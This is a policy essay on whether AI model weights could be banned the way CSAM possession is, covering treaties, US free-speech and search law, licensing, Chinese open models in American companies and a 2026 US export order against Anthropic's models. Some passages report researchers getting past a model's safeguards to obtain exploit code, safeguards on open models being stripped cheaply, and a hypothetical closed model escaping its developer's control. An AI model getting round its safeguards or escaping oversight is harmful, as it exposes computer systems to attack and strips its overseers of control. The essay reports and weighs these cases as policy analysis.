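The European Union regulates open models without banning them. Its AI Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from some of the paperwork that others must complete. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. MIRI's treaty would prohibit training above a tenth of that level. A French company that trained a model with 5×10²⁴ operations and published the weights would break the treaty's central rule but could qualify for lighter paperwork under the AI Act.

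Many, including MacCarthy and Anthropic, hold positions between these. Just Security's article recommends judging each model separately and letting only vetted researchers use the riskiest ones, such as those that could help design biological weapons. It accepts that open models speed up some innovation, noting that developers have built at least 100,000 models on Meta's Llama series. But it argues that outside audits could also provide the transparency that people praise in open models. Its author would probably agree with MIRI that some weights should not be public, and with the industry letter that most should.

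Nobody in this debate thinks people should be free to build a biological weapon with Kimi K3. But people can agree that a crime is horrific and still disagree about whether anyone may own a tool that could help with it, as they do with murder and guns.

### Could agreement come later?

MIRI expects the lack of political will to be temporary. Governments often adopt policies suddenly after seeming unwilling to, and MIRI suggests that a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support could prompt such a shift on AI.

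The history of CSAM law offers some support. Denmark legalised pornography in 1969, and shops there openly sold sexual pictures of children until a ban in 1980. The moral consensus that now seems timeless became law within the lifetimes of many of the people who enforce it. The number of countries with laws that ICMEC considers sufficient later grew fivefold in 17 years. Disagreement among governments in 1975 would therefore have been a poor reason to dismiss a worldwide ban.

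But people came to agree about CSAM as they learned more about what it does to children, and everything they learned supported a ban. No large lawful industry stood to lose from one. Evidence about open weights is likely to remain mixed, because the same model may help one person attack a hospital's computers and another defend them. More experience could bring the two sides closer, but it could also give each side better examples to support its position.

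A disaster would not necessarily settle the matter either, because the lesson people drew would depend on the cause. If terrorists used a Chinese open-weight model, many Americans would want a ban on Chinese models, and others would want a ban based on capability that covered American models too. If a closed model escaped its developer's control, people might conclude that a few powerful companies were the danger and that open models were a safeguard against them. The smaller incident in July 2026 prompted the House bill on shutting models down, but Congress still advanced the bill to promote open ones less than two months after the incident.

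A disaster could still lead governments to pass severe laws quickly if it was terrible enough and clearly caused by the public release of weights. It is harder to predict whether the public would keep supporting those laws after the fear faded, and enforcement against possession has to last for decades.

The other route is a treaty. MIRI proposes starting with modest steps, such as a joint promise by the United States and China not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two governments would then exchange information, warn each other of large training runs and test ways of checking compliance. They would agree on binding limits on training and ask other countries to join only after these steps. This is more realistic than expecting 178 countries to sign at once, and each step might build some of the trust needed for the next.

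A treaty can gain wide support without everyone giving up a useful technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties, 15 more than the Optional Protocol on CSAM, even though factories everywhere use chemicals that could go into weapons. The convention bans those chemicals as weapons but lets industry use them for peaceful purposes, subject to declarations and inspections. This is an encouraging precedent for controlling dangerous uses of AI and inspecting the companies best placed to cause harm, but a poor one for making it a crime to possess a model.

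The number of parties can also be misleading. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has 178, as many as the Optional Protocol, but is still not in force 30 years after it opened for signature. It can't take effect until 44 named countries with nuclear technology have ratified it, and the United States and China are among those that haven't. A treaty on AI capability would have the same weakness, because support from most of the world would matter little if either of the two leading AI powers stayed out.

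Governments already disagree about whether to add AI crimes to the UN cybercrime convention. According to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026), China has proposed an offence of deliberately spreading false information with AI, and Russia wants to cover criminal uses of AI more broadly. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint and want evidence of a gap in existing law before they agree to new offences. These disagreements all concern what people do with AI, and an offence of possessing weights would be even harder to agree on.

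### How disagreement limits enforcement

A ban can work without universal approval. Companies pay taxes they have lobbied against, and most would stop hosting a model if the law required it. But a government that can't count on agreement has to compel the kind of help that volunteers give in CSAM enforcement.

Microsoft voluntarily scans private messages in Europe for CSAM, and it has also signed the public letter in favour of open-weight AI. If the United States banned Kimi K3, Microsoft would presumably comply, but its engineers would have little reason to look for copies that the law didn't require them to find. The public would probably send fewer tips too, since many people who would report a neighbour for CSAM wouldn't report one for running a chatbot.

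Havens abroad would be a larger problem for a ban on Chinese models than they are for CSAM enforcement. Countries usually extradite people only for conduct that is a crime in both places, and police seldom spend much effort on something their own law allows. Few countries allow people to host CSAM, but someone could host a Chinese model openly in China, or in any other country that had not joined the ban, and American users could try to download it from there. MacCarthy cites joint police work with China as a precedent, but that work depends on both countries recognising the offence.

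Juries are a further difficulty in countries that use them. No American jury has yet had to decide whether to convict someone for possessing a general-purpose model, so the evidence comes from other contested laws. In 2010 a court in Missoula, Montana, struggled to seat a jury for a case about a tiny amount of marijuana because several potential jurors said they wouldn't convict anyone for it. The case ended in a plea deal. A programmer on trial for downloading Kimi K3 might face jurors who use a product built on it at work. Prosecutors would foresee this and bring few cases, and the few people charged could reasonably ask why the state had chosen them.

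Any ban on general-purpose weights should therefore begin with a few large developers, cloud companies and model libraries. They are easy to find, and they have lawyers and reputations to protect. Regulators can tell them exactly what to do, they can contest an order in court without anyone going to prison, and the government can withdraw a rule that turns out to be a mistake. The Senate negotiators' plan to block releases takes this approach. Hawley's bill threatened individuals with up to 20 years in prison before the country had agreed that they were doing anything wrong.

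Regulating large companies first has a drawback, because those rules don't reach people who already have a copy of the weights. Someone who thinks one copy could cause a catastrophe may find that intolerable. But penalties for individuals wouldn't reliably reach people with copies either, if foreign police wouldn't help and local juries wouldn't convict. Models built to produce CSAM are an exception, since the moral agreement that supports prison for possessing the images extends fairly naturally to a tool with no other purpose.

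## What changes when the file has lawful uses?

Suppose police learn that two people each keep a copy of the same file at home. If the file is a photograph of child sexual abuse and both know what it shows, both have committed a crime. If the file contains the weights of Kimi K3, a popular AI model, police would have to find out what each person does with the model before they could suspect either of anything. CSAM enforcement rarely requires that step, and much of the American law behind it relies on the step being unnecessary.

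### Why a match is close to proof

Few bodies may lawfully hold CSAM, and the authorities know which ones. Britain is adding a few more through the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which lets the government authorise organisations to test whether AI systems can produce CSAM. Mai and colleagues note that this exemption is not yet operating and that the United States has nothing like it. Even after it takes effect, a detective who finds a known CSAM image on a private person's laptop can safely assume that the owner had no permission to keep it.

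To convict someone of possessing photographic CSAM, prosecutors must prove that the person knew about the file, since somebody else may have used the same laptop. They don't have to prove what the person meant to do with the picture, or that it lacks merit. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, therefore describes knowing possession as tantamount to a strict liability offence, meaning one that requires no proof of bad intent.

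Obscenity is much harder to prove than CSAM, because a court has to weigh community standards and the work's possible value. In December 2023 Pfefferkorn found 7,475 decisions citing the main federal statute on CSAM and only 138 citing the one on obscene images of children. She thinks the difficulty of proving obscenity may be one reason for the gap. A law against possessing a general-purpose model would raise the same difficulty, because someone would have to judge what the model is good for.

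### One model for defence and attack

Even people who want to restrict Chinese models acknowledge that they are useful. The two House chairs made their procurement proposal in a report published by the House Homeland Security Committee. They compare the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment and DJI's drones, which they regard as security threats that Washington noticed too late. But they also write that such technology spreads "because it solves real problems for real customers".

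Much of their evidence of danger concerns hacking. In September 2026 an American AI company reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer, could build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) without human help. The company rated the model comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model that five months earlier had seemed too dangerous for general release. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released. According to the chairs, anyone can strip away its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

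The chairs also describe an actual attack in late September and early October, when somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. Public reports say the attacker used a Chinese open-source penetration-testing tool running on a model from DeepSeek, also a Chinese company.

Penetration testing is a lawful trade. A bank hires testers to break into its own systems, then repairs the weaknesses they find. If the South Korean banks had run the same tool on themselves in August, they might have found the weaknesses first. Testers also write exploits, because a working attack is the surest way to show an engineering team that a flaw is real. Defenders therefore also want the ability that alarmed people in Zhipu's model, and a developer can't easily remove it for attackers alone.

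Lawful uses don't prove that open models do more good than harm. A defender has to find every flaw, because an attacker needs only one that hasn't been repaired. A bank that lost access to an open model could rent a closed one, so a ban would deprive it only of the open model's advantages over the closed one. But those advantages are large for some organisations. A hospital that may not send patients' records to an outside company can still run an open model on its own computers.

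### What the free-speech cases protect

American governments may punish people for keeping CSAM at home, but not for keeping most other pictures there, however offensive. The Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) traces the rule through four Supreme Court decisions. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), police found three reels of obscene film in a man's house. The Court accepted that states have broad power to regulate obscenity, but held that they can't punish someone for merely possessing it in his own home.

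*New York v. Ferber* (1982) concerned a man who had sold an undercover officer two films of young boys. The Court ruled that the First Amendment doesn't protect CSAM, even if it isn't obscene. It reasoned that people abuse children to make the material, circulating it worsens the harm, and selling it encourages people to make more. It also called the value of such pictures "exceedingly modest, if not de minimis". *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) extended the exception to possession at home, in a case about a man who kept four photographs. The Court distinguished *Stanley v. Georgia*, in which the state had wanted to protect a man's mind from obscenity, because Ohio wanted to protect children by destroying a market.

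Little of the reasoning in *Ferber* fits Kimi K3. Copying the model doesn't repeat an injury to anyone, and it is valuable enough that companies build products on it. The reasoning fits some narrower models much better. Pfefferkorn suggests that Congress could write a law aimed at models trained on photographs of actual abuse, since those models depend on a crime against a real child.

*Osborne* is more helpful to supporters of a capability ban. A government that banned models able to help with biological weapons would, like Ohio, be trying to protect other people, not to control what the user thinks. But Ohio could point to children who had already been abused, while the victims of a capable model are mostly people who might be harmed later.

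The Supreme Court was unsympathetic to that kind of argument in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Congress had banned realistic images in which no real child appeared. The government argued that offenders used such images to groom children, and that the images encouraged abuse, sustained the market for real ones, and made it harder to prosecute cases involving real children. The Court rejected all of these arguments, holding that the government can't ban speech for making a crime more likely "at some indefinite future time", or suppress lawful speech as a way of suppressing unlawful speech. The case for a capability ban depends heavily on the likelihood of future crimes. And if the government banned every copy of a model because police couldn't tell which copies criminals were using, it would be suppressing lawful use to stop unlawful use.

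Congress responded in 2003 with a law against obscene images of children, whether or not the child exists. A court has now limited that law too, in the case of Steven Anderegg, a software engineer. Prosecutors allege that he used the image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop to make hundreds of realistic sexual images of young children, and sent some to a minor. They concede that the charged images show no real child. On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of one charge, for possessing the images at home. It held that *Stanley* applied and that, in *Ashcroft*, the Supreme Court had already rejected the government's reasons for an exception. Anderegg still faces charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor.

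Two of the three judges were uneasy enough about this result to write separately and ask the Supreme Court for guidance, because AI images can now pass for photographs. They recalled Justice Clarence Thomas's view in 2002 that the government might be justified in restricting a narrow category of lawful speech if such images ever made the law on real CSAM impossible to enforce. The ruling binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and the Supreme Court may still disagree with it.

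Prosecutors charged Anderegg over the pictures, not over possessing the model Stable Diffusion. They planned to show that he had downloaded the model from the internet, but only to establish the link to interstate commerce that the federal statute requires.

### Are weights speech?

The free-speech cases would restrict a ban on weights only if weights count as speech, and American courts have not settled whether they do. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it, which included posting it on the internet. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, and Peter Junger, a law professor, each sued for the right to publish encryption source code, the text that programmers write and read.

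Bernstein won 2–1 before a Ninth Circuit panel in 1999. The majority agreed that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and held that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on publication. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before they did, so the decision is not binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also ruled that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. But it said the government may regulate code for what it does, if the rule serves an important interest and burdens speech no more than necessary. A year later, the Second Circuit used similar reasoning to uphold an order against publishing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

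Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued in Lawfare in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights. Programmers write source code partly for one another to read, but nobody writes weights by hand, and hardly anyone could learn an idea by reading billions of numbers. On this argument, publishing weights is more like handing over a machine than explaining how it works.

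Defenders of open models can reply that researchers study weights to learn how models work, and publish the weights so that colleagues can check the results. This makes weights a little like the musical score to which the court in Junger v. Daley compared source code. A model also produces text and pictures, so a government could suppress ideas by banning the models most likely to produce them.

Rozenshtein is probably right that weights are less expressive than source code. The danger of suppressing ideas is harder to dismiss, especially when a ban depends on a model's country of origin. The House chairs warn that an AI model brings its developers' "priorities, assumptions, and choices" into the company that adopts it. If Congress banned Chinese models for that reason, it would be objecting partly to the content of the text they produce, and courts are much more suspicious of laws that target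 content.

A ban based on a model's country of origin could survive in court if the government had a different reason for it. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. The Court relied on the risk that China would collect Americans' data. But a Chinese model running on an American company's own servers needn't send any data to China, so that reason would be weaker.

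### Tests that reveal only contraband

CSAM is also an unusually easy case under the Fourth Amendment, which limits how the government may search for a file. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express employees opened a damaged package, found bags of white powder and called in federal agents. The U.S. Supreme Court held that an agent could look at what the employees had already seen, a rule courts call the private-search doctrine. The agent also tested the powder chemically, which the employees had not done.

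The Court decided the test wasn't a search. It could show only whether the powder was cocaine, not whether it was sugar or talcum powder. Congress had made private possession of cocaine illegitimate, so the test couldn't expose anything the owner had a right to keep private.

In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court extended this rule to a police dog that sniffed a car during a speeding stop and led officers to marijuana. The Court contrasted the dog with a thermal camera that police had pointed at a house to look for a marijuana crop. Using the camera was a search because it could also detect lawful activity, such as when somebody took a bath. Justice David Souter dissented, partly because dogs make mistakes, and cited a study in which they gave false alerts between 12.5% and 60% of the time. He also feared that the rule would let police sweep whole parking garages with dogs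 without suspecting anybody.

A hash match may seem like a more accurate version of a drug dog's sniff, because it reveals only that a file is on a list of CSAM. A trial judge made a similar comparison in the case of Nico Lowers, who had uploaded 156 files to Google Drive. Google's software matched all of them to known CSAM, and a Google employee looked at 31. A detective then opened, without a warrant, at least three that nobody had viewed.

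In *United States of America v. Nico Aaron Lowers* (2026), the Fourth Circuit rejected the comparison. The judges likened a digital file to a sealed envelope, which police may not open without a warrant even if they are sure what is inside. They also noted that prosecutors had offered no evidence of how accurate Google's software was. But they let the conviction stand because police found the evidence for it months later, after several other investigative steps.

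Other courts have reached the opposite result through the private-search doctrine. In July 2026, the Eleventh Circuit held in *United States of America v. Richard Edward Brillhart* that police could open a matched file without a warrant. A Google employee had already viewed an identical file, and the software match made a second viewing unnecessary. The court sided with the Fifth and Sixth Circuits against the Second, Fourth and Ninth, which hold that customers keep their privacy in their own copies of a file even after an employee views another customer's copy.

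Some judges have avoided deciding the dispute. One appeals court ruled that a man had consented to Dropbox's conduct by accepting its terms of service, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *7th Circuit Cases for May and June* (2026). The Institute for Justice's *Dog toys, DoorDash, and unregistered foreign agents* reports that another let prosecutors keep their evidence because a magistrate had told the officer he didn't need a warrant.

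For CSAM, this disagreement mainly affects whether police must get a warrant before opening the file. Even in *United States v. Maher*, where the government lost on the private-search question, the judges thought a match may well justify a warrant.

Police would learn much less from a match with a dual-use model. In a footnote to *Jacobsen*, the Supreme Court confined its rule to contraband, warning that someone may have a legitimate interest in privately possessing an article even if nobody may distribute it commercially. So if Congress only banned companies from hosting or selling a model, the government couldn't rely on *Jacobsen* to scan for private copies. If Congress required a licence to possess the model, a scan would reveal lawful holders along with unlawful ones, much as the thermal camera could reveal a bath as well as a marijuana crop.

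After Colorado's voters legalised small amounts of marijuana for adults, the state's Supreme Court ruled in *People v. McKnight* (2019) that using a dog trained to detect the drug was a search, because the dog might alert to something lawful. The decision rests on Colorado's constitution and doesn't bind federal courts, but the same reasoning would apply to detecting a model that many people may lawfully hold.

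The contraband rule can still apply when a few people hold an item lawfully. Some American hospitals use cocaine as a local anaesthetic, but courts still treat it as contraband because hardly anyone outside a hospital has a lawful reason to carry it.

### What a perfect match would tell police

The more people who may lawfully hold a file, the less its presence on a computer indicates a crime. Suppose, for illustration, that a country licenses 50,000 people to hold a particular model and another 1,000 hold it without a licence. Software that checked every computer and identified the file without error would flag 51,000 people, of whom about 2% would be offenders. If the file were instead a CSAM photograph held by the same 1,000 offenders, practically everyone flagged would be guilty.

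| Illustrative case | Lawful holders flagged | Unlawful holders flagged | Offenders as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAM photograph | Almost none | 1,000 | Nearly 100% |
| Model with 50,000 licensed holders | 50,000 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Same model, after a check against a register missing 2% of licensed holders | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Model with 50 licensed holders | 50 | 1,000 | 95% |

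Better matching software can't raise the 2%, because every match in this example is already correct and 98% of the people flagged are innocent. The Eleventh Circuit mentions an estimate that two different files have only about one chance in 9.2 quintillion of sharing a hash. Courts have not fixed a percentage for probable cause, the level of suspicion that a warrant requires, but 2% is surely too low.

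Police would therefore also need a register of licences. With a complete register, they could narrow the list to exactly the 1,000 unlicensed holders. If the register missed 2% of the licensed holders, 1,000 innocent people would remain on the list, and half of the homes police searched would belong to them. Errors of that size are plausible, since an engineer might use her employer's licence on a computer at home, or a firm might change its name after a merger.

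Open-weight developers already collect some of the information a register would need. They often ask for contact details before a download, according to Mai and colleagues. This records who obtained the model from the developer, but not who received a copy afterwards.

The calculation also treats anyone without a licence as an offender. It therefore includes a student whose licence expired last week and leaves out a licensed employee who uses the model to rob a bank. Police seldom make either error when they rely on a CSAM match.

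### Licensing the model, or proving intent

Governments already license things that are both useful and dangerous, which gives supporters of restrictions a good answer to much of this. In the United States, buying commercial explosives generally requires a federal licence or permit, and the government checks applicants' backgrounds before issuing one. Inspectors visit storage sites, and holders must report a theft within 24 hours. Someone who acquires explosives without a permit can go to prison for up to ten years, even if he only wanted to clear tree stumps. So the state can punish people for having an object without permission even when the object has lawful uses.

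Weights are harder to license than explosives. A quarry uses up its explosives, and an inspector can compare what remains with the records of what it bought. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing. People have also been able to download models such as Kimi K3 without a licence. If a government began to require one, everyone who already had a copy would immediately become an offender unless the law gave them time to register.

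Licences could also face a free-speech challenge. If weights are even partly speech, requiring a licence to publish them would raise the same objection that the majority in Bernstein's case had to the encryption rules. The scheme would have a better chance in court if officials had to decide quickly and by fixed criteria, so that they couldn't use it to suppress models whose answers they disliked.

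Licensing would work best for a model that has never been public and that few people need. For example, a developer might share a model that is exceptionally capable in biology with only 50 vetted laboratories. In the illustrative calculation, 95% of the people flagged for having such a model would be offenders, even before police checked a register. An unlicensed copy would then be nearly as incriminating as a CSAM photograph, and a severe penalty for knowingly keeping one could be fair.

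For a model that thousands of offices already use, the law should require proof of what the person meant to do with it, as it does for some ordinary tools. A locksmith and a burglar may own the same picks, and many American states punish people for having them only if prosecutors can show they intended to break in. Britain's new offence on CSAM generators also depends on intent. Under such a rule, finding a DeepSeek model on a bank hacker's computer wouldn't be enough, and the prosecutor would need evidence such as messages to accomplices or a list of targets.

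Intent takes time to prove, and the evidence often appears only after the crime. A country can probably accept this for bank breaches, as it does for burglary. But if a model could help someone start an epidemic, the evidence might come after people had begun to die, so the state would need to act before release by licensing the developer and keeping a register of everyone who receives a copy.

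## What changes when companies and states want the file?

People who seek out CSAM act alone or in criminal groups, and they hide what they have. Governments and companies argue about how to search for it, but none claims to need the material. Users of capable model weights are often organisations that don't want to hide their use. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said his company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026).

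Governments want weights too. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) point out in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that Singapore has built its national model on Qwen. According to an article in Just Security, most governments, universities and start-ups are likely to build on open models because they will never be able to afford to develop a leading model from scratch. Anyone enforcing a ban on weights would therefore face opponents who can lobby and sue, and some who can refuse to comply.

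### Chinese models inside American companies

Chesky's remark helped prompt a congressional investigation. In April 2026 two House Republicans, John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China and Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee, wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They asked why the companies had chosen Chinese models and what they had discussed with the models' developers, according to *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026). In July they also wrote to the food-delivery company DoorDash.

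The House Homeland Security Committee published its report on 20 November. The investigators had received documents and briefings from the three companies, as well as classified briefings, and had held closed meetings with federal agencies, industry and academics. One annex is classified, so outsiders can't check all the evidence of danger. The figures on corporate use come from the companies themselves.

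Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model it sells under its own name, on a model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the original model.

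Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation in the first 20 or so pages of the 50-page House report that any of the three companies had broken the law. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, because the weights are free to download. A ban would therefore be harder to enforce, since investigators would have no payments to trace. Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading library of open models.

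The companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best closed ones. In the ranking the committees consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models. Moolenaar and Garbarino acknowledge these reasons as "practical considerations" in their letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), and propose to win companies over with better American open models. Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in Chinese state media, quoted industry experts who called the inquiry political and warned that it would raise American companies' costs. The experts are probably right about costs, at least until an American model matches the Chinese ones on price.

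China's government wants foreigners to use the models. Its State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have written about combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". State investment funds and subsidised computing help developers absorb heavy losses. The House chairs fear that prices will rise once customers depend on the models, and note that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. But a company can keep running a copy it has already downloaded, so the developer's leverage would come mostly from newer versions.

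The report's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative and an "AI bill of materials" listing for buyers the models a product contains. They would also bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process for the federal ban. The Department of Homeland Security had already ordered civilian agencies in October to remove DeepSeek's technology from their computer systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

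None of this would stop Airbnb from using Qwen to answer guests. Even politicians who compare Chinese models to Huawei's equipment have not proposed banning ordinary private use, let alone punishing it the way the law punishes possession of CSAM.

### The export order of June 2026

The US government briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

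The government learned of Amazon's findings. According to David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both his account and Anthropic's. Sacks said the technique could make a "cyber weapon" operable, whereas Anthropic said it had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws.

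At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from using either model, whether they were abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. American citizens and permanent residents could still use both, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer, was running a script that greeted Fable about once a minute. It stopped getting answers at 9:59 pm.

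The letter was an "is informed" notice, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. The government can issue one without consulting the public. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether the law covered access to Fable, because users receive answers to their questions but never see the weights. The company Legion Legaltech made a similar argument in a lawsuit on 23 June.

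On Saturday 13 June, the day after the order, the Chinese developer Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, offered its new model GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service. It published the weights on 16 June, according to *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026). Most companies hosting the model charged $4.40 per million output tokens (fragments of words), about a seventh of the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On Hugging Face's *GLM 5.2 FP8* page, Zhipu promised "no regional limits, technical access without borders".

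Graylin and Rosenwasser regard the launch as a deliberate response to the American order. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* also calls a Saturday launch odd, but suggests that Zhipu wanted to exploit researchers' annoyance at restrictions Anthropic had placed on AI research. Either motive could explain the date, but Zhipu can't have built the model overnight. The order's clearer effect was to take a leading American competitor off the market while customers were trying GLM-5.2.

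Anthropic spent the next two weeks working with the government. It trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. On 26 June the government let it restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic it no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on future releases, as 9to5Mac reports. Fable became available again on 1 July.

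Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also describes a test of eight other models, all of which could produce the same exploit code as Fable. One of them was Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if it is right, the government cut off a model with hundreds of millions of users over something people could do with a model they had downloaded.

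### Why companies would obey a ban

By Sacks's account, Anthropic refused a request to withdraw Fable and then obeyed an order to restrict it within hours. While complying, the company protested in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order was neither transparent nor based on technical facts. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, suggests that Anthropic was keen to settle the dispute because it relied on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would be harder if investors thought the government might switch off its products.

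Most large companies have similar reasons to obey. Auditors ask about legal liabilities, and insurers seldom pay for deliberate crimes. A company also needs many people to run a model, and any of them could report the company. An outsider might also notice, as a developer did in identifying the model inside Composer 2. By contrast, a man can keep an illegal photograph on his laptop without colleagues or auditors.

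Companies can also accept substitutes. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take six months, but that it could replace most of the others almost immediately. A fine can therefore change a company's decision even if regulators catch few offenders. Suppose a banned model saves a company $2 million a year, and regulators catch one offending company in ten each year. A fine above $20 million would then cost offenders more, on average, than the model saved them. By contrast, many people who seek out CSAM continue despite the risk of years in prison, and no lawful product would satisfy them.

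The government can also pay companies to comply. When Congress wanted Huawei and ZTE equipment out of American phone networks, it funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. Most of the carriers that had bought the equipment were small and rural, and a fine might have ruined them.

Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, is less confident in companies. He told Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that they would "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money. The carriers' conduct supports his view, since they kept buying Huawei equipment after a congressional warning in 2012. But the equipment was still legal. His argument is a reason to use binding rules instead of advice, and it doesn't show that companies would break such rules.

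A company that depends on the government's goodwill may quickly obey an order that a court would have struck down. Rozenshtein notes that officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that the Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic. But Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government later asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which makes it less likely that hostility to Anthropic was the only reason for the controls. Clear criteria and a quick appeal would still matter more for a ban on weights than for one on CSAM, because nobody suspects the government of outlawing abuse images to hurt a particular company.

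Companies may also go further than the law requires. Anthropic cut off Americans whom the order still allowed to use its models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed to check users' nationality. After a vaguely worded ban on Chinese models, a hospital's lawyers might tell it to stop using an American model trained partly on Qwen's outputs, even if the ban didn't cover that model.

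Anthropic could withdraw Fable so quickly because the weights were on servers that it controlled or could cut off. A developer has no such control over weights it has published. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls on published weights can work only at the right chokepoints. The American government could direct orders at model libraries, cloud companies and large users of Chinese models.

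Procurement rules are the natural first step for those users. A supplier that wants federal contracts has a reason to learn which models its products contain, and it can decline the work if switching would cost too much. If the government later finds a danger that justifies a wider ban, it can add fines and a deadline for switching. It should reserve prison for people who deliberately deceive regulators, because fear of punishment is a poor way to influence an engineer who keeps running a model on her employer's instructions.

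### Developers beyond American reach

American officials have less influence over the companies that make the Chinese models. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The six include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. The House chairs say major Chinese developers collected the American models' answers through fraudulent accounts and networks of proxies, which disguise where requests come from.

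Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Developers everywhere do use it, and it isn't illegal in itself, but that doesn't excuse opening accounts under false names or breaking the terms on which OpenAI and Anthropic sell access. It is also unclear how much the Chinese developers gained. One American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the developers called it one factor among several.

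American companies have also helped Chinese developers lawfully. The House report cites a Forbes estimate that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year by selling training data to Chinese labs. The US government could restrict these sales to slow those labs down, because the sellers are under its jurisdiction.

Some administration officials have suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation, according to MacCarthy's article in Tech Policy Press. Restrictions on weights that are already public would mainly burden American users such as Airbnb, which has paid Alibaba nothing for Qwen. Alibaba would lose influence in the United States but little direct income from the model.

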